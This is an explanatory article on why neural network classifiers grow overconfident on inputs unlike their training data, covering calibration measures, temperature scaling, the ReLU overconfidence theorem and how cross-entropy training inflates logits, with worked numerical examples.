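# Why neural networks grow overconfident far from their training data

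## Confidence, calibration and what counts as far from the training data

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It gives each class a probability, and users commonly read the largest as the chance that the answer is right. When the input resembles the training data, this reading is often roughly accurate, or can be made so with a simple correction. But the network may also put nearly all the probability on a class that has nothing to do with the input if that input is unlike the training data. Such overconfidence matters most where someone acts on the probability, such as when a diagnostic system passes a case to a doctor only if its confidence is low.

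Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used two trained networks. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, and LeNet reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an error rate below 1% on the test digits. For each network, an evolutionary algorithm altered images at random and kept each new image that the network scored higher for some class than any earlier image. One version changed pixels independently of each other, which produced images resembling television static. Another evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

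Within 50 generations, the algorithm had produced static images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though none looked like a digit. AlexNet was generally less confident about static. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. The regular patterns received much higher confidence, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as natural photographs.

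All these images came from a search for high confidence. They prove that such inputs exist, but they don't show how confident a network would be on a strange input that nobody had optimised. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%.

### From raw scores to a confidence

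Take a network with three classes, cat, dog and bird, and give it one photograph. Its last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Suppose they are 4, 2 and 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here that gives 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for bird. The confidence is the largest of them, 84.4%.

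The probabilities of cat, dog and bird always sum to 1, even for a photograph of a lorry, so the formula cannot give "none of these" as an answer. The exponential makes the result sensitive to the size of the logits as well as their order. Doubling all three, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the confidence to 98.0%.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ is

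$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The photograph contributes 0.17 to the sum if it shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be right, and the same must hold at every level $p$:

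$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and it weights the gaps by the share of the $n$ predictions that fall in the bin:

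$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions. Five have confidences between 0.8 and 1, averaging 0.90, and three of them are right. The other five have confidences between 0.4 and 0.6, averaging 0.50, and four of them are right. The ECE is $0.5 \times |0.60 - 0.90| + 0.5 \times |0.80 - 0.50| = 0.30$. Average confidence and accuracy over all ten are both 0.70, so comparing only these averages would not reveal the miscalibration.

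ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unstable on small test sets. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, describe the Brier score as an alternative that needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a label vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the photograph above, it is 0.013 if the animal is a cat and 0.50 if it is a dog. The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the classes, while ECE uses only the highest. But it also rewards accuracy, so a low score is not evidence of calibration alone.

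The standard repair for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the confidence in the cat falls from 84.4% to 62.9%. As $T$ grows, each probability approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. Engineers keep the network's weights fixed and choose the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% this way. The network's accuracy did not change, because dividing by a positive number keeps the classes in the same order.

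Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician Cox published in 1958. They prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class. They also point out that if the held-out set contains no errors, the best-fitting $T$ is zero, and scaling makes the network even more confident. For unfamiliar inputs, the larger limitation is that the same $T$ applies to every input and is fitted only to held-out data, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the test data.

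### Ranking

Confidence can be wrong as a probability and still rank inputs usefully. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of this ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution from the training data.

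Two hypothetical classifiers each get seven of ten answers right. Classifier A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence doesn't help identify the errors, so its AUROC is 50%. Classifier B gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98, so its AUROC is 100% and its ECE is 0.287. A user can avoid all of classifier B's errors by accepting only answers above 0.985, but would be badly misled by reading 0.98 as a 98% chance of being right, since every answer with that score is wrong.

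Real networks can look much like classifier B. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 86% when it was wrong, but its confidence still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97%. Its average confidence on the random noise was 91%, but most genuine digits scored higher still, so confidence separated the noise from the digits with an AUROC of 90%. The average confidence over a set of inputs is called the mean maximum confidence (MMC), and is a common summary when the inputs have no correct label. Confidence does not always separate inputs this well. A grammatical tagger that they trained on newspaper text had an MMC of 93% on weblogs and an AUROC of only 61%, though much of that confidence may have been deserved because weblog prose is similar to newspaper prose.

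### Three meanings of "far"

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that researchers use the term ambiguously, which may lead people to believe in progress that holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data. A division into three is enough for the question of overconfidence, because a good classifier should respond differently to each of the three.

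An input is far in scale when its numbers lie beyond the range of the training data, as when every measurement in a training example is multiplied by 1,000. ReLU networks are a common family whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that these networks' confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The guarantees for averaging over plausible settings of a network's last layer also concern distance in scale. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so these results do not apply directly to images.

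An input is far by shift when it belongs to a familiar class but has been corrupted or comes from another source. Roschewitz and colleagues study changes of scanner in mammography, of staining protocol in tissue samples and of geographic location in wildlife photographs. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) formally defines this kind of shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, that leaves the probabilities of the labels given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, the same. The input therefore still has a correct answer, accuracy and ECE keep their meaning, and the best outcome is usually for the network to give that answer. Measurements of calibration under dataset shift mostly concern inputs of this kind, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated.

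An input is far in kind when it belongs to none of the classes, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane. Fooling images and random noise are also far in kind, even though every pixel is within the normal range. No answer is correct for such inputs, so accuracy is zero. Since the largest of $K$ probabilities is never below $1/K$, no softmax classifier can be calibrated on them. The best it can do is give every class equal probability. Researchers therefore report MMC and AUROC instead of calibration error. Most tests of OOD detectors, and of models that measure distance from the training data, use inputs that are far in kind. Obscure factual questions put to a language model are an intermediate case, because they have correct answers but the training text may contain no evidence for them.

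### Why the training data leave distant outputs open

The cross-entropy loss is an average over the training points, so it does not depend on the network's output for any other input. Changing a cat-and-dog network's output for an airplane, without changing its output for any training photograph, would leave the loss the same. Minimising the loss over enough data pushes the network towards the true label probabilities in the regions that the data cover. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the architecture and the optimiser happen to extend the fitted function.

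Hein and colleagues show the role of architecture by contrasting ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training point. Far from all the points, the bumps vanish, the logits approach zero, and every class gets a probability near $1/K$. In that region, a ReLU network trained with the same cross-entropy loss instead gives one class a probability near 1.

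Nguyen and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their fooling images. A classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the area its training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from any boundary, can receive high confidence without resembling any training example. They also retrained LeNet with an eleventh class made up of fooling images, evolved new images to fool the retrained network, and repeated this for 15 rounds. Evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. With AlexNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence for new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect the results differed because evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Adding fooling images to the training data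 evidently helps to the extent that their features carry over to new ones.

The training data indirectly shape a network's behaviour far from them, through the features the network learns. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one ImageNet network and ran them through a second with a different random start. The two networks agreed on the class for 64.4% of the images, out of a thousand possible classes. But a network learns features that separate its own classes, and these may be useless for recognising a new class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Learning to tell cats from dogs would not have lowered the training loss, and the network's internal features for the two overlapped so heavily that a detector based on distance between features had an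 AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

### Missing evidence and noisy labels

Low confidence can come from noise in the labels (aleatoric uncertainty) or from lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only the second kind. If a scrawled digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, careful people may label it differently, and an even split is the correct output however much data the network has seen. A single softmax output cannot separate the two kinds, since 50% for each of two classes may reflect either. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with several valid labels get markedly less certain predictions than other photographs, although they are ordinary members of the training distribution. Scores based on this uncertainty distinguished these ambiguous photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

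Separating the causes requires more than one plausible setting of the network's weights. If $\Theta$ stands for weights drawn from a distribution over such settings and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, then

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\bigr] + I(Y; \Theta)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which counts as aleatoric. The mutual information $I(Y;\Theta)$ measures their disagreement and counts as epistemic. If two networks both output 50/50, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns probability 1 to class A and the other assigns probability 1 to class B, the average is still 50/50 and the total uncertainty is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

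Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this split is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either type depending on the model and its features. The epistemic part also doesn't measure whether an input is unlike the training data. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the plausible settings of the weights converge, so their predictions no longer differ, even for an airplane.

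## Why ReLU networks approach certainty along almost every direction

Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. They derived this from the shape of the function the network computes, without assuming anything about the training data or the loss. That function consists of finitely many affine pieces, and on the outermost pieces the gaps between the logits usually grow without limit as the input grows.

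### Finitely many affine pieces

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, such as $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network computes affine functions of the previous layer's outputs and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$g^{(l)}(x) = \max\{0,\ W^{(l)} g^{(l-1)}(x) + b^{(l)}\}, \qquad g^{(0)}(x) = x$$

The last layer computes the logits in the same way but keeps negative values.

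For any given input, some hidden units are on, meaning that their value is positive, and the rest are off. While this pattern stays the same, taking the maximum amounts to multiplying each unit by 1 or by 0. The whole network then reduces to a single affine function,

$$f(x) = Vx + c$$

where the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class and the vector $c$ has one constant $c_k$ for each class.

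The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit imposes one linear inequality on these inputs, so the region is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Some of these polytopes extend to infinity. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are linear operations, and max pooling is piecewise linear, so the same description covers many image classifiers.

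A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is small enough to follow by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2 - 10), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 4 - x_1 - x_2)$$

$$z_A = 0.1\,h_1, \qquad z_B = h_2$$

The lines $x_1 + 2x_2 = 10$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 4$ divide the plane into four regions. Take the input $(1, 1)$ and multiply it by a growing scale $a$. At $a = 1$, only $h_2$ is on, the logits are 0 and 2, and class B gets 88%. At $a = 2$, $h_2$ switches off. Both logits are then zero, and each class gets 50%, until $h_1$ switches on at $a = 3.33$. From there on, A leads B by

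$$0.1\,(3a - 10) = 0.3a - 1$$

The confidence in A is 0.62 at $a = 5$, 0.88 at $a = 10$ and 0.9997 at $a = 30$. The network assigns $(1, 1)$ to B with fairly high confidence and $(30, 30)$ to A with near certainty.

### The proof

The inputs $ax$ with $a > 0$ form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through $x$. Linear regions are convex, so a region that contains two points on the ray also contains every point between them. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one.

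In this last region, the network is a single affine function, so each logit is a straight line in $a$:

$$f_k(ax) = a\,s_k + c_k, \qquad s_k = \langle v_k, x \rangle$$

The slope $s_k$ is the inner product of class $k$'s row $v_k$ with the input $x$. Two classes $k$ and $l$ have equal slopes only if $\langle v_k - v_l, x \rangle = 0$. When $v_k$ and $v_l$ differ, the inputs satisfying this equation form a hyperplane through the origin, which has no volume, just as a line has no area. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so there are finitely many such hyperplanes, and together they still have no volume. For almost every $x$, one class therefore has a strictly larger slope than all the others.

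Call that class $k$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k(ax)}$ gives its probability as

$$p_k(ax) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{a(s_l - s_k) + c_l - c_k}}$$

Every difference $s_l - s_k$ is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $a$ grows, and $p_k$ tends to 1. In the small network, each increase of 10 in $a$ adds 3 to the logit gap and divides the odds against class A by about 20.

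The slopes alone determine which class eventually has the highest probability, though the constants $c_k$ affect how soon it does. The proof doesn't use the training data, so it applies even to a network with random weights. Training changes the regions and the slopes, and therefore which class's probability approaches 1 and how far out it gets close.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides all the slopes by $T$, so the largest slope remains the largest. With $T = 10$, the small network reaches 0.9997 at $a = 270$ instead of $a = 30$. $T$ would have to grow in proportion to $a$ to hold the confidence down indefinitely, but temperature scaling uses a single fixed value. Rejecting inputs with low confidence does not help either, as Hein and colleagues point out, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100%.

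### When two rows are identical

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. The small network breaks this assumption in the region where both hidden units are off, because both rows of $V$ are zero there. That region extends to infinity. Along the direction $(3, -2)$, both units are off from $a = 4$ onwards, so both logits stay at zero and the confidence stays at 50% however large the input becomes. Inputs end up in this region along about 5% of the directions in the plane.

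The same thing happens in a larger network without skip connections wherever every unit in one hidden layer is off. Later layers then receive the same values whatever the input, so the logits are constant. Confidence can still be high, since logits fixed at 3 and 0 would give 95% confidence throughout the region.

Some classes can have identical rows while others differ. If two classes with identical rows share the largest slope, they divide the probability in a fixed ratio and neither approaches 1. If a third class has a larger slope, its probability still tends to 1.

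Hein and colleagues consider the assumption very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless its output is constant. They don't prove this, but a simple calculation makes it plausible. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 100 units whose weights point in independent random directions. Far along any given ray, each unit is off with probability one half, so all of them are off with probability $2^{-100}$, about $10^{-30}$. Trained weights are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

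### How far trained networks have to go

The theorem doesn't give the scale at which confidence becomes extreme. Hein and colleagues measured it for four networks, trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100. They trained all four with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence. They then generated images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor, 1 or greater, by which they had to multiply each image to reach 99.9% confidence. The medians below come from 10,000 trials. The last column gives the share of scaled images that still received more than 95% confidence after the researchers projected them back to valid pixel values.

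| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These networks were much less confident on noise that had not been scaled up. On a smoothed version of that noise, their mean maximum confidence (MMC) ranged from 46% for MNIST to 83% for CIFAR-10. After Hein and colleagues trained networks specifically to give low confidence on noise, scaling up the input could still push confidence to 99.9%.

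The theorem doesn't cover images, because their pixel values are limited. If the maximum is 1, an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be scaled up by a factor of only 1.25 before it stops being valid. The ray may leave the range of valid images long before it reaches its last region, and the theorem applies only in that region. Within the valid range, a ReLU network is still piecewise affine, but its confidence depends on the particular slopes and constants it learned in training.

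The projected images are valid, so the last column shows that high confidence also occurs within the permitted range. The theorem doesn't imply this experimental result, because projection takes the image off the ray. Multiplying uniform noise by 28.1 raises about 96% of its values above 1, and projection sets all of these to 1. The typical SVHN test image was therefore almost white with scattered darker specks. At the MNIST median of 1.5, only about a third of the values reach the maximum, so those images look much more like ordinary noise.

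### A classifier that returns to equal probabilities

For radial basis function networks, Hein and colleagues also derived a distance from the training data beyond which all the classes have nearly equal probabilities. With training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the logits of such a network are

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrower. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, and let $A$ measure how much the weights differ between classes, as the largest value of $\sum_i |w_{ki} - w_{li}|$ over all pairs of classes $k$ and $l$. Then for any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, every class has a probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

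$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

At distance $r$ or more from every training point, no bump is higher than $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so two logits can differ by at most $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. The condition on $r$ keeps this difference below $\log(1 + K\epsilon)$. The probabilities of any two classes are then within a factor of $1 + K\epsilon$ of each other. Since the $K$ probabilities sum to 1, each is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$.

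With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any point more than 2.64 units from all the training data. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases this distance only to 3.40, because the distance depends on $A$ only through its logarithm. In a ReLU network, multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by a hundred would make every logit slope a hundred times steeper.

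The bound also depends on distance from the training points instead of distance from the origin, so it can apply to valid images. Unfortunately, it applies equally to familiar kinds of input. If a new handwritten digit is more than 2.64 units from every training digit, the network in this example gives every class nearly equal probability, however legible the digit is. Hein and colleagues described finding a comparable guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

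### How soon the straight line begins

A ReLU network has a finite number of regions, so its output eventually becomes a straight line along any ray, but the last region could begin extremely far away. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a rate at which this happens for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error. Their proof applies to an idealised setting, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Training in this setting is equivalent to a form of kernel regression, which is easier to analyse.

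Let $v$ be a direction and $t$ the distance travelled along it. Xu and colleagues showed that there is a fixed slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h > 0$,

$$\left| \frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v \right| < \epsilon \qquad \text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\epsilon$$

Halving the permitted error therefore requires going roughly twice as far. A proof of this cannot rely on counting regions, because there is no finite limit on how many an infinitely wide network can have.

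Their experiments used ordinary finite networks with two or four layers, trained to reproduce simple functions such as quadratics and cosines. They picked 5,000 random directions for each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. Along each direction, they recorded 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the training range, and fitted a straight line to them. More than 96% of the fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect straight line. (The 96% comes from the paper's appendix; the main text gives $R^2$ as always above 0.99.) In most directions, the output became practically straight as soon as the input left the training range.

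These networks predicted numbers instead of classes, so the experiments did not measure confidence. But logits are also numbers that a network computes from its input. If a classifier's logits straighten out as quickly, the softmax part of the proof applies just outside the data. How quickly confidence then rises depends on how steep the logits are.

Linear extrapolation can also be correct. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough training data covering every direction from the origin. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) provide a comparable case for classification in *Calibrated and uncertain?*. They generated points in a plane from two overlapping classes, so they knew the true class probabilities at every point. In one of their two datasets, a point's distance $r$ from the origin follows a gamma distribution with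 the same shape for both classes but twice the scale for the second. The true logit gap in favour of the second class is $0.25r - 2.08$, the kind of function a ReLU network produces along a ray. At a distance of 100, the true probability of the second class is therefore almost 1.

On this dataset, the ReLU networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly in the sparse outer part of the test data. On the other dataset, where the true gap is curved, they underestimated the probability of the first class in that region and then overestimated it.

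Grefsrud and colleagues also tested points 80 to 120 units from the origin and others 700 to 1,000 units away, although the training data thinned out by about 30. Most of their neural network methods gave one class a probability of about 1 at both distances. A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that falls back on its prior assumptions where it has no data, stayed at about 0.5. In the outer part of the test data, falling back on these assumptions made it less accurate than the ReLU networks on the dataset with the straight logit gap. Near-certainty can therefore be correct far from the data, but the network would have extended its logits in the same way if the true probabilities had followed a different pattern there.

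Networks trained with some settings gave less extreme probabilities at these distances, but they had learned poorly and did badly on ordinary test data.

### Growth in only some of the inputs

In practice, the numbers in an input rarely all grow together. *Know Your Limits* (2020) examines the case where one input dimension grows and the others stay fixed. Under some additional assumptions, all the logits go to plus or minus infinity and the probability again concentrates on one class. The probabilities also become less and less sensitive to small changes in the input, so these predictions would look stable if tested with slightly altered inputs.

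*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to any subset of the inputs. Its classifier predicts the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a point in time. That point can be far beyond the training period while the numbers that describe the scan stay in their usual range.

Their proof uses a simple substitution. Split the input into a part $u$ that grows and a part $w$ that stays fixed, and split the first layer's weights in the same way. That layer then computes

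$$W_u(au) + W_w w + b = W_u(au) + b^*, \qquad b^* = W_w w + b$$

The fixed inputs only change the constant term. The result is an ordinary ReLU network whose only input is $u$, so the original theorem applies to it.

Hoffmann and Klein carry over the assumption that no two rows of $V$ are identical, but the extension needs a slightly stronger condition, that the rows differ in the columns for the growing inputs. If a network's output doesn't depend on time, its rows can still differ in the columns for the scan, but its confidence stays the same however far time advances. A network that has learned to use time would normally meet the stronger condition.

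Hoffmann and Klein tested the effect on records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of ageing and dementia. They trained a standard ReLU classifier on data from 2005 to 2008 to predict which of three disease stages a patient was in. Its ECE was 0.10 on test data from the same period, 0.52 on data from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on data from 2023 to 2025. The later test sets have only 92 and 11 observations, and ECE is unstable on so few. The patients had also aged, so the jump in the time input may not be the only cause of the higher ECE.

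The simulation had 1,000 patients and ten severity levels, and it also tested times before the training period. The network adapted its last layer to each patient's history. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 14% outside the training period, where its expected calibration error was 0.64, so it remained highly confident while misclassifying most cases.

### Other activation functions

Many recent networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that multiplies its input $u$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. A GELU network has no linear regions, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But the two functions are almost the same far from zero. GELU gives about 4.999999 at $u = 5$ and $-0.000001$ at $u = -5$.

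A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but a network of them can grow in both. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with one input and 64 hidden GELU units, trained to reproduce $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3. Of the 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and grew to the right, while 30 had negative weights and grew to the left. The output therefore rose on both sides, with a slope of 5.50 on the right and $-5.93$ on the left. At $x = 200$, the output was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

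In repeats with different widths and random starting weights, the outputs of 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides. The exception fitted the data badly and ended up with only positive input weights, so its output flattened out on the left.

Rocha and colleagues measured only regression networks, and they limit their claim to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. By the same softmax argument, if the logits of a plain GELU classifier approach straight lines with different slopes, the probability of the class with the largest slope again approaches 100%. Transformers also commonly use GELU, but their normalisation layers rescale the internal values, so the argument doesn't carry over to them.

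A network with a bounded activation function in its last hidden layer, such as sigmoid (0 to 1) or tanh ($-1$ to 1), has bounded logits, so its confidence stays below a fixed limit under 100%. But that limit may be too high to matter. If the logits of two classes level off with a gap of 7, the confidence settles at 99.9%. When Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, three of their four neural network methods sometimes became more uncertain far from the data without losing accuracy, but the improvement was not consistent across datasets or amounts of training data.

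## How cross-entropy training inflates logits and confidence

The steeper a ReLU network's logits are along a ray from the origin, the sooner its confidence approaches 100%. Training with cross-entropy makes them steeper. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits, and nothing in the loss confines this growth to inputs that resemble the training data.

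### A gradient that never reaches zero

For one training example with label $y$, the cross-entropy is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and bird, and suppose it shows a cat. The derivatives are $-0.156$, $0.114$ and $0.042$. Gradient descent moves against them, so it raises the logit for cat and lowers the other two, although the network already has the right answer.

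With two classes, only the gap $s$ between the correct logit and the other one matters. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and its derivative has size

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{s}}$$

The magnitude of the derivative is 0.12 at a gap $s$ of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The answer is correct once $s$ is positive, but the derivative never reaches zero, so each further training step widens the gap slightly.

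If every training example has a positive gap, multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by some $c > 1$ multiplies every gap by $c$ and makes every term $\log(1 + e^{-cs})$ smaller, so no finite weights minimise the loss. With even one error, the loss is lowest at a finite $c$. If nine examples have a gap of 2 and a tenth has a gap of $-1$, this value is $c = 1.52$, since beyond that point the growing penalty for the error outweighs the gains on the other nine. Mattei and Loureiro observed that the best-fitting temperature is zero on a held-out set without errors, again because scaling up the gaps always lowers the loss when all of them are positive.

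### Logarithmic growth

The shrinking gradient slows the growth without stopping it. Suppose a two-class gap follows its own gradient in very small steps. When the gap is large, it grows at a rate of about $e^{-s}$, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = e^{-s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d}{dt}e^{s} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx \log t$$

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the gap and divides the loss by about 10.

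Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier's weights grow at this rate. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training point correctly. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, as cross-entropy is, and the step size must be constant and small enough. To simplify the notation, flip the sign of every input in the second class, so that a correct answer always means $w^\top x_n > 0$. From any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are then

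$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w^\top x_n \geq 1 \text{ for all } n$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Gradient descent approaches this boundary because each point contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$, so the points with the smallest gaps eventually dominate the gradient. The weights' direction converges slowly, with an error that shrinks like $1/\log t$ for almost all datasets. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for more than two classes.

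The limiting direction of the weights depends on the optimiser. In their experiments, the widely used optimiser Adam reached zero training error but did not converge to the maximum-margin boundary. However, the weights must grow without limit under any method that drives cross-entropy to zero on separable data.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to deep networks in which multiplying all the parameters $\theta$ by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with $L$ equal to its number of layers, because each layer contributes one factor of $c$. Lyu and Li also assume that the loss has an exponential tail and that at some point in training it falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Their proof covers ReLU networks only when gradient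 descent takes infinitesimally small steps, and for steps of finite size it requires a smooth network.

Under these assumptions, the parameter norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. The logits are proportional to the $L$th power of the norm, so they again grow like $\log t$. The parameters' direction approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though the margin there may not be the largest possible.

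The proof doesn't cover networks with constant terms, but Lyu and Li found similar behaviour when they trained one on MNIST. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the training loss dropped below $10^{-800}$ after 9,000 epochs (passes through the training data). A loss that small requires a logit gap of more than 1,800 on every training digit. Longer training also had the benefit of moving the decision boundary further from both training and test images.

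### The effect on unfamiliar inputs

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) separates the logit vector $z$ into its length and its direction:

$$z = \lVert z \rVert \, \hat{z}$$

The direction of the logit vector alone determines the predicted class. Increasing the vector's length raises the confidence in that class, which lowers the training loss on correctly classified examples.

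For an unfamiliar input, the same increase in length raises confidence without any new evidence. With two classes, a logit gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. Multiplying the logits by 2 raises the confidence to 0.88, and multiplying them by 5 raises it to 0.993, while the predicted class stays the same. Since a ReLU network's logits eventually grow linearly with distance from the data, a network with larger weights also becomes nearly certain closer to the data. The small network from the previous section reached a confidence of 0.9997 at a scale of $a = 30$. With its last layer's weights doubled, it reaches the same confidence at $a = 16.7$.

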